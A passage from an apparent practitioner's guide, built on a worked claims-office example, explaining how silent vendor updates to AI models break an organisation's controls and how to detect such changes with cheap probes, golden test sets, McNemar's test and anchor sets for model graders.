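The idea comes from research on people who work with AI advice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) borrowed the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the table, the score is 860 out of 900, or 95.6%.

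*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers. The paper compared two copies of the same model, trained on the same images and differing only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other produces negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, on 5.2% of the test images and leaves accuracy unchanged. A vendor that retrains a model can therefore break a customer's control without intending to change anything.

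Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models. In *MUSCLE*, they adapted successive versions of several small open models to the same tasks. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 changed accuracy from 72.74% to 72.91%, with 10.27% negative flips. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by more than eight points, with only 3.09% negative flips. Across their experiments, smaller gains in accuracy tended to come with more negative flips. This should worry a customer whose vendor describes an update as minor because its benchmark results hardly changed. The models are old and small, though, so the percentages may not apply to the ones vendors sell now.

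Both groups also reduced the flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one. Yan and colleagues cut the rate from 6.44% to 2.35% in one experiment, with almost the same overall error. Echterhoff and colleagues cut the Llama figure to about 6.1% and also raised accuracy. A customer who rents an endpoint can't train the model, but can ask the vendor for a negative flip rate along with the accuracy, and should check which denominator the vendor used. Yan's rate is a share of all cases (4% in the table), but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the share of cases that the old version got right (4.4%).

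That paper tests whether signals available when the model runs can predict which of the old version's right answers will turn wrong, and, as its title says, finds no dependable one. The office therefore can't use such a signal to send only the doubtful claims to an examiner after an update. It has to run the new version on real cases and compare its answers with the old version's.

### The prompt and the parser

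A prompt is a control that depends on the model's earlier behaviour, because its author has usually adjusted the wording until a particular model gave acceptable answers. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how such prompts perform when the model changes. The model had to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The texts were 1,000 public comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, 74 of them toxic.

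The researchers compared five models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023, treating each of the ten possible pairs as an update from the older model to the newer. They also wrote four prompts: a short instruction placed before the text, the same instruction placed after it, a longer prompt describing what toxicity looks like, and the short instruction with two worked examples.

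Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of ten updates, four prompts and two sets of texts, usually by more than 5%. The updates turned 10.9% of individual answers from right to wrong. At least one answer went from right to wrong in 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy.

The same update could help one prompt and harm another. When the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from a March 2023 snapshot to a June one, accuracy on the public comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples. Two customers using the same alias with different prompts could have reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenAI had improved the model. The effect of an update also depended on the task. An earlier update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, lowered accuracy on the GitHub discussions by an average of 16.8 points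 and raised it on the public comments by 11.8.

The models are now several generations old, and accuracy is a weak measure for the public comments, as it was in the claims office. Labelling all 1,000 comments non-toxic would have been right 95.9% of the time, which beats every model and prompt in the study. A fall in accuracy there can just mean more false alarms. The GitHub results are more troubling, because 90% of the regressions were toxic discussions that the newer model missed. The negative flips in the claims office were also cases that the control exists to catch.

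Adapting a prompt to a new model takes time. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a commercial system that handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month and needs a new underlying model roughly once a year. Prompts are tuned to a particular model, so testing a candidate with its predecessor's prompt can make a good model look bad. After a silent update, however, the old prompt is still in use, so its results are the ones that matter. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and that a structured procedure built around a stored set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks. Without such a set, a customer could spend an entire 60-day notice period adapting its prompts.

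The parser depends on the form of the reply. Suppose it takes the first number it finds. The old model always began with the score, but after an update the model writes that it found 3 concerns and then gives a score of 0.85. The parser reads 3, which is not a valid score, so the software passes the claim to its error handler, the code that runs when something goes wrong. The programmer who wrote the handler may not have realised that its return value decides what happens to the claim: if it returns 0 to keep the queue moving, the office pays the claim, and if it returns 1, an examiner reads it.

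Error handlers hide failures in practice. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects coped when vendors withdrew the models they used. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, about 8%, the software had carried on with an apologetic message, an empty result or some other substitute. One program for identifying dog breeds told every user that the dog was a golden retriever. Another project's analysis feature failed silently in production for weeks. Vendors announce retirements, unlike silent updates, but the same kind of error handler can catch both a missing model and an unreadable reply.

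### The filter for handwritten receipts

The office's filter adds 0.10 to claims with handwritten receipts because the old model scored them too low. If the vendor improves the model's reading of handwriting, the filter will still add 0.10, and claimants with handwritten receipts will face a review at a true score of 0.70. If they are mostly customers of small repair shops, the office will be treating that group more suspiciously than other claimants. The new model may also have a new weakness, such as with digitally altered invoices, that nobody has written a filter for.

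Resetting the threshold doesn't repair the filter, because the correction for handwritten receipts was also set on the old scale. Under the earlier example of g, a claim with a handwritten receipt that scored 0.70 used to reach 0.80 with the 0.10 correction, and an examiner read it. The updated model scores the same claim 0.586. The correction raises that to 0.686, which is still below the reset threshold of 0.716. At that point on the new scale, the correction would need to be about 0.13 to have the same effect.

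There is little direct research on filters of this kind. The closest work is by Echterhoff and colleagues, who argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can cause problems, though earlier work treated it as harmless. Users may have found ways to cope with a model's familiar mistakes, and these stop working when the mistakes change. The researchers therefore also count every case where the new answer is both wrong and different from the old one. Their argument applies more strongly to a filter, because its code will keep correcting for the old mistakes, whereas a person might notice that they have changed.

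Another common filter sends a case to a person when the model's output seems uncertain. Ma and colleagues tested whether regressions occur mainly in such cases by giving a model the same text 20 times and measuring how often its label varied. Answers that flipped varied more on average, but in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same label all 20 times, so a filter for uncertainty would have missed most of them.

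### The review quota

The office's limit of 650 reviews matters when an update raises scores. If 1,300 claims reach 0.80, the examiners read the 650 with the highest scores. As long as the order of the claims is unchanged, those are the same 650 they would have read before, and the update does no harm. In this respect, a quota is more reliable than a threshold. The limit did not help when the flags fell to 296, because it was only a maximum. It would have protected the office then too if the office had treated 650 as a target and filled the remaining places with the claims that scored next highest.

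A quota fails when the ranking changes. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial model, on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Transpara scores mammograms from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of examinations get a 10. One Swedish trial used that score as its quota, so two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest.

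The newer version ranked cancers better. For cancers found by screening, the AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the number with a score of 10 rose from 642 to 689 out of 737. Of these cancers, 58 moved up to 10 and 11 dropped below it, a net gain of 47. Both radiologists had rated the images as at least moderately suspicious in three of the 11. Among 200 cancers found between screenings, 23 moved up and 24 moved down.

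Under the Swedish rule, the 11 cancers whose scores dropped would have had one reader instead of two. That reader might well have found them, so they should not be counted as missed. Most programmes would accept the exchange of 11 for 58. Lowering the cut-off to give the 11 a second reader would also give one to a large number of healthy women, because thousands of examinations score 9. The new version also gave a 10 to about 5% more examinations, so second readers would have had more work. Larsen and colleagues tested one vendor's model on images from one make of machine, and other updates could reorder cases more or less than this one did.

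When a quota is always filled, the workload stays the same after an update, so the length of the queue can't reveal a problem. The share of reviews that find an invalid claim is more informative with a quota than with a threshold. If the examiners always read 650 files and the share falls from 24.6% to 20%, they are finding 130 invalid claims instead of 160, and the other 30 have probably gone through unread.

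### The examiner's sense of when the model is wrong

An experienced examiner may know that the model is nearly always right about duplicate invoices and often wrong about water damage, so she spends five minutes checking duplicate invoices and half an hour checking water damage. This is a sensible use of her time as long as the model's accuracy on each doesn't change.

Bansal and colleagues tested how an update affects this kind of knowledge. They paid people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's judgement, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves, which neither earned nor lost money. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To do better, a player had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance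 on objects that were both blue and square.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update removed some of the old mistakes and added none, and their results improved. Another group got a version that was equally accurate but made mistakes in new places. They did worse than players would have done with the old version, because their experience with it now misled them and they had to relearn when to trust Marvin. At 85%, even someone who accepted every judgement without looking would have gained an average of one cent per object.

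The game made relearning easier than it is in most offices. Players found out after every round whether they had chosen well, and their results eventually recovered. An examiner who gives duplicate-invoice claims only five minutes each may never learn that the model has begun to misjudge them. But examiners know a good deal about claims and might use that knowledge to spot a strange judgement, while the players knew only what they could see of the objects.

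A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 patients and then on 5,000. With one method, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model was right in only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. This is an extreme case, since few vendors train a new version on 25 times as much data. Telling examiners the date of an update and asking them to read every kind of claim with equal care for a few weeks takes relatively little effort.

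### The register

To find its controls, the office can search its code for every place that uses the model's reply, and then ask the people who work with the scores what they do differently because of how the model behaves. The second step turns up the private spreadsheets and the informal rules. Each control gets a row in a register, which might look like this for the claims model:

| Control | Behaviour it assumes | Evidence for it | What would show that the assumption has failed |
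|---|---|---|---|
| Review threshold of 0.80 | 160 of every 200 invalid claims, and about 5% of valid ones, score 0.80 or more | Last validation, on the version in use at the time | Stored claims with agreed answers cross 0.80 when the office reruns them; monthly flags move well away from 650 |
| Prompt and parser | Every reply has one score between 0 and 1, in the agreed place | Sample of replies from the last validation | Unreadable replies; long runs of identical scores; a parsed score that differs from the one a person reads in the reply |
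| Handwritten-receipt filter | The model scores these claims about 0.10 too low | An audit by a former colleague; date and sample size unknown | A fresh sample of these claims shows no shortfall, or a different one |
| Limit of 650 reviews, highest scores first | The top 650 scores contain most of the invalid claims | Last validation | A full quota finds clearly fewer than 160 invalid claims; a random audit finds more among the claims paid unread |
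| Examiners' judgement of when to look closely | The model makes its mistakes in the same kinds of claim as before | None recorded | Examiners overrule the model on kinds of claim where they used to agree with it; second readings find mistakes in files they read quickly |

The failure signs need numerical thresholds before anyone can act on them, and the thresholds depend on how much the figures vary in an ordinary month. The evidence column is useful straight away. An entry such as "date and sample size unknown" means the office can't tell whether the filter was right even for the old model, and may do better to remove it than maintain it.

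The gap in the last row is worth filling while the present version is still running. The office could ask each examiner to write down which kinds of claim they trust the model on and which they don't, and then compare the answers with a few hundred closed files. After an update it will be too late, because the examiners will be describing a mixture of the old model and the new one.

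## Test whether the vendor's model has changed

The claims office has a register of five controls that depend on the old model, and the vendor may not say when it replaces that model. Two layers of testing work better than sending a few hundred stored claims through the endpoint every hour and comparing the scores with last month's, which would be expensive when most runs would find nothing. In the first layer, a very cheap test runs often and detects almost any change in the model, though it can't show whether the change matters. When that test raises a warning, or the vendor announces an update, the office reruns its golden set to see whether and how its own decisions have changed.

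Each layer can miss a change that the other detects. A vendor might retrain a model slightly, in a way that the cheap test detects easily, without moving any claim across the 0.80 threshold. Or it might tighten a safety filter, which the cheap test would miss because it sends only the letter "x".

### A test that uses one token

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. These log probabilities reveal much more about the model than the text does. If an update lowers the probability of a word from 62% to 58%, the model will usually still write that word, but its log probability moves from −0.48 to −0.54.

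The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, because the vendor processes each request together with other customers' requests and on different graphics processors. The office therefore can't just check whether today's numbers equal yesterday's. The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025, log probability tracking, compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Do this ten times.
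2. Later, send the same request ten more times.
3. For each token that appears in any reply, average its log probability over the earlier ten replies and over the later ten. Where a reply's list leaves a token out, use the lowest value in that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
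5. Pool the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

With m tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ for the earlier and later averages of token i, the statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m.

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their averages were −0.40 and −1.60 and are now −0.46 and −1.50, so S is (0.06 + 0.10)/2, or 0.08. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give 0.08 or more, p is 0.004. This works because if the model hasn't changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like the random ones.

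One token is enough because most changes to a model alter all its weights, which slightly affects the output even when the prompt is unrelated to the change. To measure how small a change the test could find, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models and made 58 altered copies of each. The test could usually detect even a single step of extra training. It did worse with LoRA, a form of training that needs less computing power and changes the weights much less.

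### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Many vendors don't return log probabilities. When the researchers tried OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them. A later method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities.

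The effect depends on the model's temperature setting. Let d be the gap between the raw scores that the model gives tokens A and B, and let T be the temperature. If no other token is in contention, the model writes A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

With a tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises d to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, P(A) moves from 50% to 51%, and it would take thousands of requests to be sure of the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, P(A) jumps to more than 99%. But if A had already been well ahead, say with d at 2, the same update would have had no visible effect at that temperature, because the model would write A every time before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit for a tied prompt and vanishes for any other.

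Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variation in the vendor's servers make near-ties behave like them. To find prompts that produce near-ties, the researchers sent very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then recorded 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and afterwards needed only three replies per prompt for each check. An unchanged model with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The probability that all five prompts do this by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

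The older alternatives compare longer texts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects replies to 25 prompts and tests whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. Another method reruns part of a public benchmark, in this case 100 algebra questions. The AUC measures how well each method ranks changed models above unchanged ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

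| Method | What the vendor must return | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing, as published | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The figures for border inputs and for Model Equality Testing at temperature zero come from the later study, which used more models and some smaller changes, so a difference of a few hundredths in AUC between rows means little. Even within the earlier study, the margins of error for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, but the difference in cost is clear. All the models tested had nine billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers couldn't repeat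 the experiment on a large commercial model without its weights.

### What the tests found on real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues ran log probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, so several companies may serve the same model in different ways. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

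Nobody outside the providers knows the true number of changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. That rule would miss many small changes. They found no changes for OpenAI, which is encouraging for its customers, but the result covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes occur independently, it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint a year, or one every two years and four months.

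Chauvin and colleagues ran the border-input test once a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified changes on eight. One was at the provider Together AI, which confirmed in its public changelog that on 29 January 2026 it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters. Two others, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have had a similar cause, because Together AI had redirected the same DeepSeek model a few days earlier. The other five changes are unexplained.

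Eight changes in 23 days is a much higher rate than in the earlier study, but this doesn't show that changes have become more common, because the researchers followed different endpoints and used a different rule for counting changes. The rule counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. OpenAI's faulty image handling in GPT-6 Sol lasted three days, so it would not have counted even if the test had sent photographs.

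### What defeats the cheap tests

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some vendors hide it. The first word the customer sees then comes after hundreds of hidden tokens, so the customer cannot see the near-tie at the start. The border-input search failed for this reason on two OpenAI open-weight models that Amazon serves. Some current models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, also reject the temperature setting that the method needs.

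A minimum output length is less of a problem. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, though not through its own endpoint. At the prices used in the table, paying for 16 tokens instead of one raises the yearly cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that works on current models. The test repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Asking five such questions 50 times each (250 requests) cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For these four, the test reached the right decision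 more than 99.5% of the time.

The researchers designed the test for customers of a *relay*, a company that resells access to other companies' models and might substitute a cheaper one. The claims office could use its own vendor's replies from last month as the reference. But the experiments compared different models, some from the same family, so they don't show whether the test would detect a small update to a single model.

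The test can also report a difference when only the settings have changed. It did so every time the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol as the model but gave it a persona, a long irrelevant context or an instruction to favour certain options. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier. Under minor changes, the test reported no difference in at least 69% of its audits.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, regard a test's sensitivity to the system prompt as a defect. They added a system prompt, in one condition just a single space, to five open models without changing the weights. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, Model Equality Testing reported a different model in 10 (67%), and a method based on the ranking of replies did so in 8 (53%). Their own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. This test raised one false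 alarm (7%) and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

That is a clear improvement for a customer who suspects a reseller of fraud, but the claims office has less reason to want it. A hidden instruction from the vendor can move the scores as much as new weights can, so what Wang and colleagues count as a false alarm may be the warning the office needs. The tool test is useful after the cheap test reports a change. If the model still picks the same tools, the vendor may have changed its instructions but kept the model, and the office can ask the vendor about that.

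A provider that wants to hide a change could recognise test queries, such as a lone "x" sent every hour, and send only those to the original model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use prompts that look like ordinary traffic and send each one only once. They run their own copy of the model on the same prompts and check where the vendor's reply ranks among the copy's replies. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. This requires a copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some test questions private and replacing them regularly. When they trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools, it passed the test on questions it had trained on but failed on new ones.

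A provider can also send only some requests to a different model. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for part of the traffic, and the test stopped detecting the substitution once GPT-4o answered half the requests. The same pattern can arise by accident. Anthropic's routing errors in 2025 affected only a minority of requests, so a test that sent just a few could easily have missed them. The office's vendor is probably not trying to cheat, so accidental faults like these are the more likely danger.

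Some vendors' software accepts only a completed claim form, so the office can't send it an "x" or a question about colours. Every day, the office could instead resubmit the same five old claims that scored very close to 0.80. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works, but the reasoning is the same as for border inputs, since claims at the threshold are the first to cross it when the scores move.

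### False alarms from looking too often

An hourly test makes 8,760 comparisons a year. If the office treated every p-value below 0.05 as a change, it could expect about 438 false alarms from a model that never changed, and staff would soon ignore them all.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured a common version of this mistake. Teams often compare recent results with a baseline using a standard test at the 5% level, and repeat the test whenever a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed. Each test was sound on its own, but every repetition added another chance of a false alarm.

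Li's solution treats each new result as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The office starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each result gᵢ arrives, it chooses how much to bet, λᵢ, and the stake then multiplies by

1 + λᵢ(q − gᵢ),

where q is the average result at the start. If the average is still q, the bets are fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem of probability called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 10 is at most 1 in 10, no matter how often anyone looks. If results have fallen below q, the stake tends to grow until it crosses the line. (A second set of bets covers a rise.) *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a vendor's endpoint. It uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, whereas border inputs may stop being tied after a change, so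 that the customer has to find new ones.

More simply, the office can set a strict limit, repeat the test when a result exceeds it, and rerun the golden set only if the second result also exceeds it.

### Building the golden set

A random sample of 400 claims would make a poor golden set for the claims office, because only about eight would be invalid. A set of 200 invalid and 200 valid claims would work better. Its mix won't match an ordinary month's, but the office can calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately and apply each to its real mix of claims.

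A suitable set of invalid claims is hard to collect, because most of those in the office's files are there because the old model flagged them and an examiner confirmed the suspicion. A test set made only of these could show which claims a new version no longer catches, but not whether it catches any that the old one missed. To match the old catch rate of 80%, 40 of the 200 invalid claims should be ones that the old model passed. To find those 40 by random audit alone, staff would have to read about 9,350 paid claims, a whole month's worth. The office will have to collect them slowly, from audits, tip-offs and payments it later recovered, or ask examiners to write realistic ones and label them as invented.

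Two examiners should decide each answer independently, without seeing the model's score, and a third should settle disagreements. Claims the first two disagree about should stay in the set because they are often near the threshold. Without them, the set would contain mostly easy cases, whose outcomes an update is unlikely to change.

Based on the register of controls, the test set also needs enough claims with handwritten receipts to test the filter, some long or oddly formatted claims to test the parser, and a few accounts of violence to test the vendor's safety filter. Chishti and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, with separate tests for each category of risk and a gate that blocks an update if it fails any test. Their early trials across several model versions suggest that tests aimed at one risk can find a decline that is not visible in an overall score.

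Each rerun should send the claims through the same prompt, settings, parser and filter as live claims, and the office should store the raw replies as well as the scores. When new kinds of claim appear, such as those for electric bicycles, the office can add them as a separate group, but it should keep the original 400 unchanged because a comparison between two dates is valid only for claims in both runs.

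### Comparing two runs

Suppose the office runs the set in March, then runs it again in April because the cheap test gave a warning. A result is right if the model flags an invalid claim or passes a valid one.

| | Right in April | Wrong in April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| Wrong in March | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 336 | 64 | 400 |

The share of right results fell from 87.5% to 84%. If the office treated the two runs as separate samples, it would get a p-value of about 0.16 and might conclude that the fall was due to chance. That would ignore the main advantage of a golden set, which is that the same claims appear in both runs. The 374 claims with the same result in both months don't show which version is better, so the evidence comes from the other 26, of which 20 became wrong (negative flips) and 6 became right.

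If the two versions were equally good, a claim that changed would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b claims newly wrong and c newly right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 6)² / 26 ≈ 7.5.

If nothing has changed, the probability of a value above 3.84 is less than 5%. With so few claims, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly. The chance that 26 fair coin tosses split 20 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.009. The model has very probably become worse on these claims.

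The office can then look at valid and invalid claims separately, provided it planned to do so beforehand. Suppose 18 of the 20 claims that the model newly gets wrong are invalid claims it now passes, and one of the 6 it newly gets right is an invalid claim it now flags. The catch rate has fallen from 160 in 200 to 143 in 200, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The new version fails because the office's pass mark was 160 in 200. In an ordinary month, it would let through about 17 more invalid claims than before.

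Meanwhile the false alarms among the valid claims have fallen from 10 to 7. If that rate held, examiners would have fewer than 500 files to read each month.

A p-value above 0.05 wouldn't prove that accuracy hadn't changed. If the 26 claims had split 18 to 8, the exact p-value would be about 0.08, even though the share of right results would have fallen by 2.5 points. The office should compare the catch rate with its pass mark whatever the p-value is, and add more claims if the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the rate meets the mark.

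### Run the unchanged model twice

The same model can score the same claim 0.81 today and 0.79 tomorrow. To interpret a rerun, the office needs to know how often this happens, which it can learn only by running the set twice while the model is the same. The office should do both runs at the start, because the old model may be gone after a silent update.

Suppose these two runs differ on 17 claims, with 9 newly wrong and 8 newly right. Then many of the 26 changes between March and April would probably have happened anyway, so there is little point in asking the vendor to explain each of the 20 newly wrong claims. McNemar's test still holds, because random changes go in both directions about equally often.

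The two runs also reveal a kind of update that McNemar's test can't detect. If a new version gets 30 claims wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong, b − c is zero and so is the statistic. But the results for 60 claims have changed instead of the usual 17, so the model has clearly changed, and the filter and the examiners' habits may no longer fit it.

The direction of the changes can also reveal a badly built test set. An office might collect only claims that the model judged correctly, as a standard to maintain. Random variation can then only turn correct judgments into wrong ones. If the model's judgments change on 12 of the 400 claims, all 12 will be newly wrong, and the exact p-value will be about 0.0005 even though the model hasn't changed. The office can avoid this by choosing the claims first and then taking the baseline from a fresh run.

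*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows how much of the apparent difference between versions can be random. The study had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. For a pipeline that keeps the top 30%, replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 changed 37% of the selection. That was only 12 percentage points more than when one version scored the proposals twice.

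### When the grader can change too

The claims model returns a score, which the office can check against an agreed answer. If the office also has a model draft its refusal letters, those are harder to check, because two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common. Many organisations use a second model to grade such text, since paying people to read it all would be slow and expensive. That second model usually comes from a vendor too, so it can also change without notice.

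Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that a grade can change even when the text stays the same. If the average grade for refusal letters falls from 4.2 to 3.9, the chart can't show whether the letters got worse or the grader got stricter. They also found that newer graders are not reliably better. Among the successive versions they compared, only one step, between two small models, gave a robust gain in accuracy.

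Operators can test for a change by keeping a fixed set of letters that people have already graded and having the machine grader mark them again from time to time. Li calls these letters *anchors*. The letters and the human grades don't change, so if the gap between the human and machine grades changes, the machine grader has changed.

Li tested this by replacing one grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a slightly more generous one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, partway through a simulated stream of chatbot answers. When the method used 200 anchors and regraded one for every five new answers, it detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on a second collection of texts. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs on each collection.

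Having too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the grader much harsher, the smaller set was so slow to react that 48 of 60 runs attributed the shift to the product, which hadn't changed.

Detecting the change of Gemini models took about 500 new answers, or about 100 regradings. An office that sends 160 refusal letters a month would need about three months to collect 500 new answers, but it can regrade all 200 anchors in an afternoon whenever it suspects a change.

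Once the office knows that the grader has changed, it has to decide whether it can still use it. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- **The level of the grades has moved, but the order is the same.** The office can convert the new grades to the old scale, just as it can reset its threshold when an update keeps the claims in order.
- **The order has changed.** No conversion can restore it, so the office has to grade the old letters again with the new grader, or keep the old grader if it still can.
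- **The grades have bunched together.** The new grader no longer separates good work from bad, and the office shouldn't use it.

When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific and sensible explanation for each one. Someone who read a few explanations would have seen nothing wrong. The average score had risen, so reporting only the average would have made the new grader look more lenient.

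Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the grader are enough to identify the kind of change, but a small set can give a wrong estimate of the change's size. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, it was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the larger pool. The two versions gave different results on whether a proposal passed the cut-off for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool. The same checks suit the claims model, because it also returns a score. The office can first check whether the 400 scores have bunched together, then whether their order has changed more than it did between the two runs of the unchanged model, and only then whether their average has changed.

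A fixed grader can also go out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement between a grader and the people whose standards it is meant to apply, and notes that a change in the cases alone can cause it. A grader that agreed with the office's staff about letters on water damage may disagree with them about letters on electric bicycles. The old anchors won't reveal this because they include no letters on electric bicycles, so people also have to grade some recent letters.

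An office that can run an open-weight grader on its own machines avoids part of the problem, since nobody else can change it. If it has to rent a grader, it should at least use a different vendor's model to write the letters, because one update could otherwise change both. It should also keep old letters so that, when the average grade falls, it can have today's grader mark last quarter's letters again. If the old letters' grades have fallen by the same amount, the new letters probably aren't worse.

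## Monitor the decisions when correct answers come late or never

Because the claims in a golden set stay the same, it can reveal a change in the vendor's model but not a new kind of fraud, a fault in the office's claim form or an examiner who has stopped reading closely. To catch those, the office has to watch its live claims, and it will never learn for certain whether it decided most of them correctly. Choosing what to watch is also hard. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

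### Four signals

The office can draw on four kinds of evidence. In general, the sooner a signal arrives, the less it proves.

| Signal | When the office has it | What a change in it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: types of claim, missing fields, number of photographs | As each claim arrives | The office is receiving different or less complete claims | Whether any decision is worse |
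| Output rates: share of claims flagged, spread of scores | The same day | The scores have moved | Whether the claims or the model changed, and whether it matters |
| Reviewer overrides: share of flagged claims that examiners clear | Within days | Examiners and the model agree more or less often | Which of them is right; anything about claims paid unread |
| Confirmed outcomes: appeals, audit findings, recovered payments | After weeks or months, or never | A particular decision was right or wrong | All the decisions that nobody checked |

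A silent update doesn't change the inputs, so it would show up first in the share of claims flagged. But that share can stay level while something is wrong, for example if claims become riskier just as the model starts to score them lower.

Overrides would mislead the claims office, even though they look like the best compromise because they come quickly and involve a person's judgement. The share of flagged claims that examiners clear falls from 75% to 66% after the update. This looks like an improvement, but the office now pays an extra 60 invalid claims that the examiners never see.

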